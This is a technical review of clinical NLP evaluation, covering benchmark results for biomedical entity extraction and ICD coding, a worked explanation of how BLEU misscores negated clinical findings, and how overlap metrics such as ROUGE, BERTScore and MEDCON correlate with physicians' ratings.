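Worked examples in the prompt can help by showing the model where a span ends and that it must copy the text exactly. Wu and colleagues found that five examples substantially improved entity and event extraction, and suggest that the examples clarify definitions and criteria that the instructions leave vague. Older results on BLURB show that the gain isn't reliable on every dataset.

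### General models against trained ones

*Evaluation of large language model performance on the Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark* (Feng, Ronzano and colleagues, May 2024) reports tests of five models on the 13 datasets of BLURB, with no examples and with three. GPT-4 had the best score of the five on 11 datasets, but it trailed PubMedBERT on entity recognition and relation extraction. PubMedBERT is a small model trained on research abstracts and then separately on each dataset. The gap was 15.5 to 31.6 F1 points on the five entity datasets and 24.8 to 41.5 on relation extraction (identifying how two drugs interact, for example). On the PubMedQA questions, GPT-4 and the open model Flan-T5-XXL both beat the leading trained system.

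GPT-4 is now several generations old, so those figures are out of date. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the entity tests with GPT-5. The table also includes PubMedBERT's scores from *Enhancing Biomedical Named Entity Recognition via Multiple Programming Languages Instruction Tuning* (2026). For GPT-4, it gives the scores for the best prompt of each kind.

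| F1 | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, three examples | GPT-5 | PubMedBERT, trained | Best trained system in Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 76.5 | 78.2 | 88.6 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Diseases (NCBI) | 64.7 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 86.9 | 90.9 |
| Genes (BC2GM) | 51.2 | 54.7 | – | 83.4 | – |

GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap on chemicals and none of it on diseases. A likely reason is that the borders of disease names are harder to determine. A chemical name is often a single word, while a disease name tends to come with modifiers that may or may not belong to it. Hou and colleagues also identify extraction that depends on exact borders as a remaining weakness.

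The examples had mixed effects. GPT-5 did slightly worse on chemicals with five examples (87.4) than with none. Feng and colleagues got GPT-4's best disease score by picking examples similar to each text, whereas Hou and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same examples throughout. This may be why GPT-4 kept up with GPT-5, although the two teams also used different prompts and scripts. On a second disease dataset, similar examples lowered GPT-4's score.

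All of these texts are research abstracts. On BRIDGE's clinical texts, the best zero-shot score was 49.4 for entities and 31.8 for event extraction, both from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In event extraction, a model must find an entity and its attributes, such as timing or severity, and event-level scoring counts the whole item as wrong if one attribute is wrong. A model that got each of three parts right 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right 61% of the time.

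In the newest comparison, the Japanese one from November 2026, Han and colleagues used published case reports with 113 entity types, which distinguish, for example, a finding in the patient from the same finding in a relative. Without task-specific training, the best of their nine open-weight models, MedGemma-27B, reached a relaxed F1 of 0.337, against 0.836 and 0.841 for the two trained BERT systems. After training on 1,672 annotated sentences, MedGemma reached 0.908. The researchers caution that the two conditions also differed in other settings. Even so, 1,672 sentences are far too few to teach a model medicine or Japanese, so they must have mostly taught it the annotators' conventions. Medical specialisation made no consistent difference. The team did not test the leading proprietary models, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times, so it is unclear how far the best models of late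 2026 still trail on spans.

*“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports a similar result on French records from a Swiss hospital. On marking names, dates and other identifying details, the best of the six small models reached a macro-F1 of 0.34, while a trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached 0.94. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, almost always correctly answered a question about two invented sentences hidden in a long discharge letter (F1 99.8%), so the small models' low scores were evidently not due to trouble retrieving facts from long texts.

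General models score much higher when they don't have to mark where an entity starts and ends. *ClinBench*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, tests whether models can fill in set fields, such as the stage of a tumour or whether a patient has atrial fibrillation, and compares each reply with a template. Among the 11 models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged an F1 of 0.83, LLaMA3.1-70b 0.82 and GPT-4o-mini 0.81. GPT-3.5-turbo is older and weaker than GPT-4, and its best scores on BLURB's five entity datasets were between 0.42 and 0.66. The two benchmarks also use different texts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that needs the tumour stage but not its location in the report would learn little from a span benchmark.

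Newer models do better still on this kind of task. In *Decoding Complications* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted free-text entries from a stroke registry into 89 categories with an F1 of 88.9%, and a revised prompt raised this to 92.4%. The revised prompt's F1 on the same entries was only 88.3% when measured against the annotators' initial labels instead of the final reference, so changing the reference affected the score about as much as changing the prompt.

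### What a near-miss code costs

Coding does not require marking where each entity starts and ends, but the list of labels is very long. ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10 for diagnoses, has over 70,000 codes, and a coder picks the few that apply to a hospital stay.

Coding has the lowest scores of BRIDGE's eight task types. The best zero-shot result was 9.9, from DeepSeek-R1, and five examples raised the scores only to about 15. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports F1 scores from 0.19 to 0.35 on billing codes, with GPT-4o and two Claude models tied for the highest. The two benchmarks' scores aren't directly comparable because BRIDGE's category covers several code systems and mixes accuracy on whole documents with F1 on single entities, while MedHELM covers only ICD-10 codes for English notes.

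Exact scoring ignores the hierarchy of ICD codes. For the man with COPD, the reference codes were J44.1 (COPD with an acute worsening) and I10 (hypertension). A model that returns J44.9 (unspecified COPD) and I10 has one hit, one false alarm and one miss, for an F1 of 0.5. It would get the same score if it returned the code for a broken ankle instead of J44.9. As with spans, omitting the near miss would raise the score, in this case to 0.67.

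A code scored as a near miss may sometimes be correct. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) gives M54.50 instead of M54.5 (low back pain) as an example of a close but wrong code. The US version of ICD-10 replaced M54.5 with three longer codes in October 2021, and M54.50 is the general one, so a model can lose the point for giving the current code when the reference uses an old one.

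Tangchitnob and colleagues had models link each entity to SNOMED CT, an international terminology that arranges clinical concepts in a hierarchy. One model mapped the Thai for "cannot sleep" to insomnia, but the reference used a separate concept for the symptom. Accepting concepts closely related to the reference raised Gemini's F1 from 44.7 to 54.6 and GPT-4.1's from 38.6 to 53.1, which reduced the gap between them from 6 points to 1.5. This relaxed score is more useful to a researcher looking for everyone with a sleep problem, while the strict score is more useful for billing because insurers pay by the exact code.

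A perfect score isn't attainable. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that some codes in MIMIC-IV stand for conditions that the discharge note never mentions.

### Code lists and search tools

Professional coders look codes up, so a model that has to produce them from memory is also being tested on recall. It can understand the note perfectly and still write the wrong code. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* comes close to isolating this recall problem. In one test, a model could ask unlimited questions of a program that held the correct codes and their descriptions but could not reveal the codes themselves. On one set of synthetic notes, the model still reached an F1 of only 44, and a system that looked codes up in an index of descriptions did better.

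Yock and colleagues measured the effect of tools on coding 150 discharge summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 coded the summaries from memory, then with nine tools for searching the official index, tables and guidelines, and then inside CodeSeeker, a fixed sequence of lookup and checking steps. The researchers split the results by how often each code occurs in the training data of PLM-ICD, a model trained specifically for MIMIC-IV.

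| F1 | Rare codes | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD (trained) | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Opus 4.6 from memory | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |
| Opus 4.6 with search tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Opus 4.6 in CodeSeeker | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |

The tools nearly doubled Opus's F1 on rare codes and raised it less on common ones, which a model is more likely to have memorised. The trained model was strong on codes that appeared thousands of times in its training data and weak on the rest. A benchmark made up mostly of common codes would therefore favour the trained model, while one that gave rare codes equal weight would favour Opus with the tools.

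Search tools don't help with a code that the model never looks for. US rules require separate codes for an injury, how it happened and often where. On 153 notes with such codes, CodeSeeker scored almost zero. Opus scored 0.280 on the common codes when it could choose freely among tools, up from 0.050 without tools. PLM-ICD, which doesn't search at all, scored 0.435. Across the models with tools, 66% to 86% of the missed codes had never come up in any search. The code for the place of an accident is easy to overlook because the rules require it even though often nothing in the note prompts a search.

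Listing the codes in the prompt can help more than search when the code system is obscure. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) had models assign codes from the German fee schedule for private patients to radiology reports. GPT-5 scored 0.11 from memory and 0.58 when the prompt included the official definitions and two worked examples. An ensemble of five small models, trained on reports from the same hospital, scored 0.70.

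The team then removed the reports and codes that depended on the hospital's own surcharge rules, which nobody could derive from a report's text. On the remaining 350 reports, GPT-5 scored 0.895 and beat the trained models. The cleaning also removed most of the MRI reports, so the two samples differ in more than the surcharges. Still, much of the trained models' advantage on the original sample probably came from having learned one hospital's billing rules, and they might well lose it at another hospital.

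## How BLEU is computed and what it does to a clinical summary

A summary has no list of spans or codes to match, so researchers often score it by how many words it shares with a reference summary. One common score of this kind, BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), comes from machine translation. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 because developers were changing their translation systems much faster than people could rate the results and needed a quick way to check whether a change had helped.

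The original design allowed for many good translations of the same sentence. Papineni and colleagues compared each output with several references by different translators, and counted a run of words as a match if it appeared in any of them. They also calculated one score for the whole test set, adding up the matches from every sentence before dividing. A good translation of a single sentence may differ from all the references by chance, but over hundreds of sentences such differences should affect competing systems about equally.

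### The formula

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference. The sum normally runs from n = 1 to n = 4, and each weight wₙ is 1/4. The exponential is then the geometric mean of the four precisions pₙ (the fourth root of their product), so the whole score is zero if any precision is zero.

The precisions are "clipped", which means that an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the" repeated seven times, clipping lowers the single-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7, because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

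Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a model could score highly by returning a single phrase that matches the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, is meant to prevent this. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output's length c is less than the reference's length r, BP = exp(1 − r/c), which is about 0.37 for an output half as long as the reference. For a whole test set, c and r are total lengths. The final score is between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

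### A missed "no"

Suppose the reference is "no evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct", meaning a scan showed no sign of a blood clot in the lungs. One model returns "evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct". Another returns "ct negative for pe", which is how a busy doctor might write the same finding as the reference.

| | "evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct" | "ct negative for pe" |
|---|---|---|
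| Meaning | Reversed | Correct |
| Single words matched | 6/6 | 1/4 |
| Runs of two | 5/5 | 0/3 |
| Runs of three | 4/4 | 0/2 |
| Runs of four | 3/3 | 0/1 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 7/6) = 0.85 | exp(1 − 7/4) = 0.47 |
| BLEU | 0.85 | 0 |

The first output reports a clot that the patient doesn't have, but loses points only for being one word short. Precision checks only the words in the output, so the missing "no" doesn't lower it. Another correct output, "No evidence of pe on ct", would be much closer to the reference and still score 0. It differs only by a standard abbreviation, but it shares no run of four words with the reference.

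BLEU was not built to score a single sentence against one reference, as this example does. Adding a second reference, "ct negative for pe", would raise the correct output's score to 1. The wrong output would stay at 0.85, because all its n-grams would still match and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length, which would still be the longer one.

Pooling the counts over many notes would also remove the zeros, since a few notes nearly always contain a four-word match. But pooling evens out only accidental mismatches. If a model habitually writes "pe" and the clinicians who wrote the references spelled out "pulmonary embolism", it loses points on every note about that condition.

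### Why there is usually one reference

Clinical summaries usually have one reference because the hospital has already written a summary it can use, the brief hospital course in the discharge note. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes a dataset of 109,000 hospital stays with these summaries as references.

Writing a second reference would take much more work for a clinical summary than for a translation, because a translator needs only the original sentence, while a clinician would have to read the patient's record. The 109,000 stays have about 2 million source notes, roughly 18 per stay. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the input averaged 3,937 words per patient, so writing a second reference for all 403 test cases would mean reading about 1.6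 million words.

### Why word overlap misses clinical quality

BLEU goes wrong on clinical summaries for several separate reasons, and extra references would fix only some of them.

Clinicians often use different terms for the same thing. "Myocardial infarction", "MI" and "heart attack" refer to the same event, and "afebrile" means "no fever", but these equivalent terms have no words in common. Translations also vary in wording, but news and official documents contain far fewer abbreviations, and several reference translations can cover many of the common alternatives.

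Summaries also differ in what they include. One doctor might mention that a patient needed potassium and another might leave it out, and both summaries could be good. If the model's output includes a fact that the reference omits, that fact adds unmatched n-grams, however useful it is. Content varies less in translation because translators aren't supposed to add or drop anything. A clinical reference may also contain information that the model can't get from its input. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that up to 39% of the content of discharge summaries comes from outside documents or the clinician's inference.

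BLEU doesn't weight words by clinical importance, so "no" counts for as much as "on". Suppose the reference is "no evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct". The output "new evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct" changes one word and reverses the finding, yet it scores 0.81. The output "no sign of pulmonary embolism on ct" also changes one word but keeps the finding, and it scores only 0.64. The scores differ only because of the changed word's position. The first word belongs to four of the output's n-grams and the second to seven, so changing the second breaks more matches. BLEU also treats swapping "left" for "right", or 5 mg for 50 mg, as a one-word change.

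BLEU has this weakness in translation too, where a sentence that loses its "not" can still score well. It matters less there because developers mainly use BLEU to compare the general quality of two systems over a large amount of text, and an average over all the words is a reasonable guide to that. It matters more in a discharge summary, where a single wrong word can change a patient's treatment.

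BLEU compares the model's summary with a clinician's reference summary, not with the patient's record. If the model mentions a course of steroids that the clinician left out, BLEU counts those words as unmatched whether the course is real or invented. BLEU doesn't use the source text in translation either, but a complete translation contains everything in the original, so the reference is a good substitute for it. A reference summary is a poor substitute for the record because it leaves most of it out.

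The reference can also be wrong. When Gao and colleagues checked the physicians' notes for ten patients, four had errors in the number of days since surgery. An automated screen then flagged possible errors of this kind in 288 of the 4,538 references (6.3%), which the researchers regard as a lower bound. When the reference has such an error, a model that works out the correct day from the record gets a lower BLEU score than one that repeats the physician's mistake.

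Length has a large effect on BLEU even when the content is sound. A summary that copies half of the reference word for word has perfect precision but scores 0.37. One that contains the whole reference plus the same amount of other accurate text scores about 0.5, because only half of its n-grams match. Doctors choose how much to write, whereas a translation's length depends mostly on the original. In the cardiac study, the references ranged from 151 to 747 words, even after the researchers had removed the shortest ones.

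Evidence from other fields is consistent with this. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, reviewed 284 published correlations between BLEU and human judgement and concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose problems in translation systems, but not to evaluate other kinds of systems or individual texts.

### One name for many scores

A BLEU score also depends on settings that papers often leave out. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same output from one translation system several times, changing only how the scoring script prepared the texts. The main step in this preparation is tokenisation, which splits a text into the units that the script counts as words. For German to English, the score ranged from 31.2 to 33.0 depending on the tokenisation, and ignoring capital letters raised the highest score to 34.2.

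These differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers report. Post also tried to find out which settings seven well-cited papers had used, but couldn't tell for certain for four of them. The score also depends on the number of references. In one English-to-Finnish test, adding a second reference raised a system's score from 22.04 to 25.25.

The same problem can arise in many ways in clinical text. A script may treat "5mg" as one word and "5 mg" as two, or split "71-year-old" at the hyphens. If the reference in the example had "CT" in capitals and the script were case-sensitive, the wrong output's score would fall from 0.85 to 0.64.

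Another setting is the longest n-gram that the script counts. BLEU-4 is the usual version, while BLEU-1 counts only single words. *BLEU Score*, the documentation by Lee, Li and colleagues for a widely used program, includes a sentence that scores 0.75 on BLEU-2, 0.62 on BLEU-3 and 0.50 on BLEU-4. A high BLEU-1 score is especially easy to get because common words such as "the" and "patient" match in almost any summary.

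Smoothing replaces the zeros that would otherwise make a whole score zero. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compares seven smoothing methods. The table shows the scores of the example outputs under three of them, followed by BLEU-1 without smoothing.

| Setting | "evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct" (wrong) | "no evidence of pe on ct" (right) | "ct negative for pe" (right) |
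|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, no smoothing | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU-4, zero counts become 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4, one added to the counts for runs of two or more | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| BLEU-4, successive zero counts become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The correct sentence scores from 0 to 0.71, depending on the smoothing setting. The wrong sentence has no zero n-gram precisions to replace, so it scores 0.85 under every setting and always ranks above the correct one.

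Smoothing matters mainly when a script scores each summary separately and then averages the scores. Chen and Cherry point out that a score for a whole test set doesn't need it, because at least one output will have a four-word match. Averaging changes the result even when no summary scores zero. Lee and colleagues give a pair of sentences that score 0.59 when the program pools their counts and 0.62 when it averages their separate scores.

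Post therefore wrote sacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenisation and prints a short line of text recording the settings. Readers can compare scores from two papers if both publish this line, the settings match and the test set is the same. Without the line, readers can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the models.

### BLEU in two papers from 2026

Researchers still report BLEU for clinical summaries. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (April 2026), Santhosh, Abbas and colleagues compared five models on synthetic clinical notes from the Asclepius dataset. In September, Gao and colleagues published a study using MIMIC-IV records of patients who had undergone coronary bypass surgery. They tested several general models and their own system, LiteMedDoc, which adds processing steps to the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Both papers evidently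 report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Synthetic notes (BLEU) | Bypass surgery records (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | 12.57 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 10.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.98 | 4.89 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 6.89 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 5.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 0.12 |
| LiteMedDoc | – | 13.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on similar summaries | – | 16.49 |

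Two models appear in both papers. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than GPT-4o-mini on the synthetic notes but much lower on the surgery records. This could reflect a real difference in the models' abilities, but the tasks also differ in almost everything that affects BLEU. Santhosh and colleagues asked for two sentences on the diagnosis and the outcome of treatment, while the surgical references averaged 310 words. Neither paper specifies tokenisation or smoothing when describing its metrics, although Santhosh and colleagues have published their code. None of the models is a frontier model as of late 2026, so the scores are more useful as examples of how researchers use BLEU than for choosing a model.

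The references for the synthetic notes, which Santhosh and colleagues describe as human-written, are probably the dataset's own answers. Kweon, Kim and colleagues, who created Asclepius, used GPT-3.5-turbo to write those answers, as well as the notes and instructions (*Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model Built on Synthetic Clinical Notes*, 2024). Physicians helped refine the prompts and reviewed samples. If the references are those answers, the BLEU scores measure how closely each model's wording resembles that of a 2023 model that was following a different instruction.

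This weakens the paper's main conclusion about summaries, that the medically trained ChatDoctor writes them most reliably. Kweon and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers about real hospital notes on a scale from 1 to 4, where a 2 means that the answer omits something crucial. On notes from MIMIC, ChatDoctor averaged 2.32, compared with 3.39 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Their test covered several kinds of task and left out the other four models in the 2026 comparison, so it doesn't show that ChatDoctor's first place is wrong, but it does give a reason to doubt that a BLEU of 12.57 indicates reliability.

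Santhosh and colleagues describe the BLEU scores as "confirming linguistic fluency and precision" and write that the models added no invented facts. BLEU can't establish either point. A fluent paraphrase can score near zero, and detecting an invented fact requires comparing the summary with the note. BLEU and the paper's two other summary scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, don't make that comparison. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that these scores can't fully capture clinical correctness or safety.

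The surgical study has physician-written references, which makes it a better test, but much of the variation in its BLEU scores probably comes from style. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 4,135 other summaries of bypass operations from the same hospital raised its score from 1.77 to 16.49. Those summaries reflect what surgeons consider important, but they also contain many stock phrases. The trained model scored 2.47 on records of lung operations. Some of that drop may be a real loss of quality, since its other scores also fell, and there were only 34 lung cases. But phrases learned from heart surgery would also match few of the n-grams in a summary of a lung operation.

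LiteMedDoc instead gets its examples of house style by retrieving summaries of similar past cases for each patient and putting them in the prompt. With a condensed version of the record but no examples, the BLEU score was 5.27, and adding the examples raised it to 12.80. The examples may well have helped the model choose better content too, and BLEU can't separate that effect from a closer match to house style.

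The study also reports AlignScore, which uses a language model to check factual consistency and often conflicts with BLEU. Condensing the record raised Llama's BLEU from 1.77 to 5.27 but slightly lowered its AlignScore, from 22.75 to 20.67. Llama 3.1 70B had a BLEU about 50 times that of Mistral 7B but a slightly lower AlignScore. BLEU can therefore rise sharply without any gain in AlignScore, though AlignScore also makes mistakes, so the summaries with higher BLEU may still have been more accurate.

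BLEU also fell as records got longer. LiteMedDoc scored 21.08 on records of up to 3,000 words, 14.02 on those between 3,000 and 5,000, and 5.94 on longer ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to more complicated hospital stays, and their other scores also fell on the longest records, so the summaries probably got worse. But a longer record gives the doctor and the model more facts to choose from, which would reduce the overlap even between two good summaries. A hospital whose patients have longer records could therefore get a lower BLEU from the same system.

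The researchers list a published BLEU of 12.40 for another system, WisPerMed, but warn that it comes from a broader group of patients and isn't directly comparable with their own scores. They also asked 15 cardiac surgeons to rate ten summaries, but all ten came from LiteMedDoc, so the ratings can't show whether BLEU ranked the models in the right order.

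## How well overlap scores agree with clinicians

Papers on clinical summaries usually report BLEU alongside ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore or MEDCON, metrics designed to fix particular faults in BLEU. Researchers can test whether these fixes work by asking clinicians to rate a set of summaries and checking whether the metric ranks them in a similar order.

### ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore and MEDCON

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 originally measured recall, which is how much of the reference occurs in the output, counting single words and pairs of adjacent words respectively. BLEU measures precision, which is how much of the output occurs in the reference. Leaving out half of the reference therefore lowers recall directly, but it lowers BLEU only through the brevity penalty. Current ROUGE programs usually compute precision as well and report F1.

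ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence rather than runs of a fixed length. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. With the earlier reference "no evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct", the false output "evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct" shares a series of six words, so precision is 6/6, recall is 6/7 and F1 is 0.92. The correct output "ct negative for pe" shares only "ct", so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/7 and F1 is 0.18.

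| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct" (wrong) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| "no evidence of pe on ct" (right) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| "ct negative for pe" (right) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Allowing gaps between matching words helps. The score for "no evidence of pe on ct" rises from 0 to 0.77 with ROUGE-L, which still counts the matching words on both sides of the abbreviation. ROUGE-L also ignores where in the sentence a changed word appears. BLEU scored "new evidence of pulmonary embolism on ct" above "no sign of pulmonary embolism on ct", even though only the first reverses the finding. ROUGE-L gives both sentences 0.86, so the wrong one no longer scores higher than the correct one, but it still scores the same.

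*Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge...* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) describes METEOR as the harmonic mean of precision and recall over single words. METEOR also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem, so "improving" matches "improved". Abbreviations are harder to match because METEOR compares words one at a time, and "pe" stands for two words.

BERTScore compares words by similarity rather than exact matches. A neural network called BERT turns each word in the output and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. For each output word, BERTScore finds the reference word with the most similar vector and records the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. The mean of these values is the precision. Doing the same for each reference word, matched against the output,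 gives the recall, and F1 combines the two.

A summary can now get some credit for "afebrile" where the reference has "no fever". Gao and colleagues class METEOR and BERTScore as measures of similarity in meaning, which is reasonable for synonyms but overstates how well they handle negation. In the false report of a clot, six of the seven reference words still have a near-perfect match. Opposites such as "increased" and "decreased" also tend to have similar vectors, because they occur in the same kinds of sentence.

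BERTScores also sit in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Summarization*, prompted GPT-3.5 once as a medical expert and once as "a mystical wizard in Middle Earth". The wizard prompt lowered BLEU from 11.1 to 4.3, but BERTScore only from 90.5 to 89.7. A reader who took 89.7 as a grade out of 100 would think the wizard prompt had produced good summaries.

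MEDCON measures how much the medical concepts in two texts overlap and ignores all other words. It uses a program called QuickUMLS to search both texts for terms from the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue that gives all the names of a concept the same identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same concept. MEDCON includes only concepts from certain groups, such as disorders, drugs and anatomy.

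But a set of concepts doesn't record whether the patient has them. The false report and its reference both mention pulmonary embolism, so the false report would get a perfect MEDCON score. "ct negative for pe" would get one only if the program linked "pe" to pulmonary embolism, and "pe" can also stand for pleural effusion. A wrong dose of the right drug wouldn't lower the score either.

There is also a case for scoring exact words. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* used a version of ROUGE with penalties instead of a comparison of vectors, partly because paraphrasing a critical medical term can introduce an error that vectors may not reflect. The study used an automatic score because there weren't enough experts to read the summaries.

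### Agreement on individual summaries

Clinicians typically rate summaries from 1 to 5, and a metric has its own scale, so researchers usually compare only the order. Spearman's rank correlation does this by ranking the summaries once by the metric and once by the clinicians' ratings. If d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

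The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Van Veen and colleagues' study, which Nature Medicine published in revised form in 2024, is an early source of figures on how well overlap scores agree with clinicians about clinical text. Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with those of human experts without knowing which was which. Five radiologists read 100 radiology reports each, and five hospital physicians read 100 patient questions and 100 progress notes each. For every pair of summaries, they marked on a five-point scale which was more complete, which had less false information and which had less unimportant material.

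Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, tested 30 metrics on reports of positron emission tomography (PET), a scan often used in cancer care. Language models wrote the "impression", the section in which the physician sums up the findings. One physician rated four models' impressions for 200 reports, and a second rated those for 20 of the same reports.

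The table gives the rank correlations listed in *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record*, a systematic review by Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025).

| Metric | Completeness (Van Veen) | Correctness (Van Veen) | Conciseness (Van Veen) | Quality of PET impressions (Tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.398 |
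| BERTScore | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.407 |
| MEDCON | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.15 | – |
| BARTScore | – | – | – | 0.474 |
| BARTScore adapted to PET reports | – | – | – | 0.568 |

In the three columns from Van Veen and colleagues, each metric measured how similar GPT-4's summary was to the human one, while the physicians judged which was better. The researchers correlated each metric with the size of the physicians' preference, ignoring its direction, and then reversed the sign of the correlation. A coefficient of 0.225 therefore means that physicians tended to see a slightly larger difference in completeness when the two texts had fewer words in common.

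In one progress note, for example, GPT-4 listed hypotension, anaemia and COPD, all of which the human expert had missed. Extra diagnoses like these lower the overlap. If the physicians then strongly prefer GPT-4's version, the case raises BLEU's correlation with completeness, even though the better summary had a low BLEU. The coefficients are therefore of little use for judging whether a high BLEU indicates a good summary, and the labels in Du and colleagues' table, such as "Completeness of clinical text summarization", omit this distinction.

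When no clinicians are available, Van Veen and colleagues recommend word-based metrics for judging completeness, and BERTScore and MEDCON for judging correctness. This advice is based on small differences in correlation. For correctness, BERTScore's correlation with clinicians' judgments is 0.02 higher than ROUGE-L's, but with 300 pairs of summaries each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.06. Their more general conclusion, that correlations of about 0.2 are too low for these metrics to replace human reviewers, doesn't depend on those differences.

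The PET study is a more direct test because the physicians rated the models' own texts. If scores and ratings both roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation can be converted into the chance that a metric gives the higher score to the better of two randomly chosen texts. BLEU's correlation of 0.41 corresponds to about 64% and the adapted BARTScore's 0.57 to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two physicians' ratings correlated at 0.65, or about 73%, so the best metric came fairly close to the level of agreement between physicians, though the physicians' figure comes from only 20 reports.

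BARTScore uses a language model, BART, to calculate how probable one text is given the other. Tie and colleagues trained it further on PET reports from their own hospital, which raised its correlation from 0.47 to 0.57. Some of the gain may come from learning that hospital's phrasing, in which case it would be smaller at other hospitals. They also built a metric from PEGASUS, one of the models they were comparing, and PEGASUS scored highest on it. That looks circular, although PEGASUS also scored highest on the adapted BARTScore.

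The correlation in the PET test pools all the impressions from four models, which ranged from an old, weak design to a good one. A metric can do well on such a mixture by separating the weak model's texts from the strong model's, even if it's poor at ranking texts by the same model. In Van Veen and colleagues' reader study, the metrics scored only summaries from GPT-4, so differences between models could not improve their results.

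Few researchers check how well automatic metrics agree with human evaluation. Du and colleagues reviewed 196 studies, published between January 2023 and November 2024, that applied generative models to real health records. The studies used 35 automatic language metrics, but only three studies calculated this agreement. The claim in the review's abstract that no metric had a strong correlation with human evaluation is fair. The results section omits the word "strong", and the resulting claim of no correlation is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.57 in the review's own table.

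### Agreement on whole models

Item-level agreement is how well a metric matches people's ratings of individual summaries. Someone choosing a model needs system-level agreement, which means that the metric's average scores rank the models in the same order as people's average ratings. A metric can be poor at the item level and still good at the system level, because random errors cancel out in an average.

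The main argument for using BLEU is that a metric that is unreliable on single summaries can still be useful for comparing models when its scores are averaged over many summaries. This fits the purpose for which Papineni and colleagues designed it. Suppose a metric has a correlation of only 0.2 with the quality of one model's summaries, and its errors are random. Suppose also that the standard deviation of average quality across models is 0.3 times the standard deviation of quality among a single model's summaries. The metric's averages would then have a correlation of about 0.7 with the models' average quality with 250 summaries per model, and about 0.9 with 1,000.

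Averaging cancels out random errors, but not a consistent difference in wording, such as a model's habit of writing "pe". Van Veen and colleagues reported a possible example. FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2, older models built to convert one text into another, did very well on BLEU but worse on the other metrics, which suggests that they matched the references' wording better than their meaning.

Reiter graded published correlations as high (at least 0.85), medium (0.70 to 0.85) or low (0 to 0.70). These thresholds were adapted from those that a German institute for assessing medical treatments uses for surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as viral load, used in place of a patient's actual outcome. Every coefficient in the table above is low by this standard.

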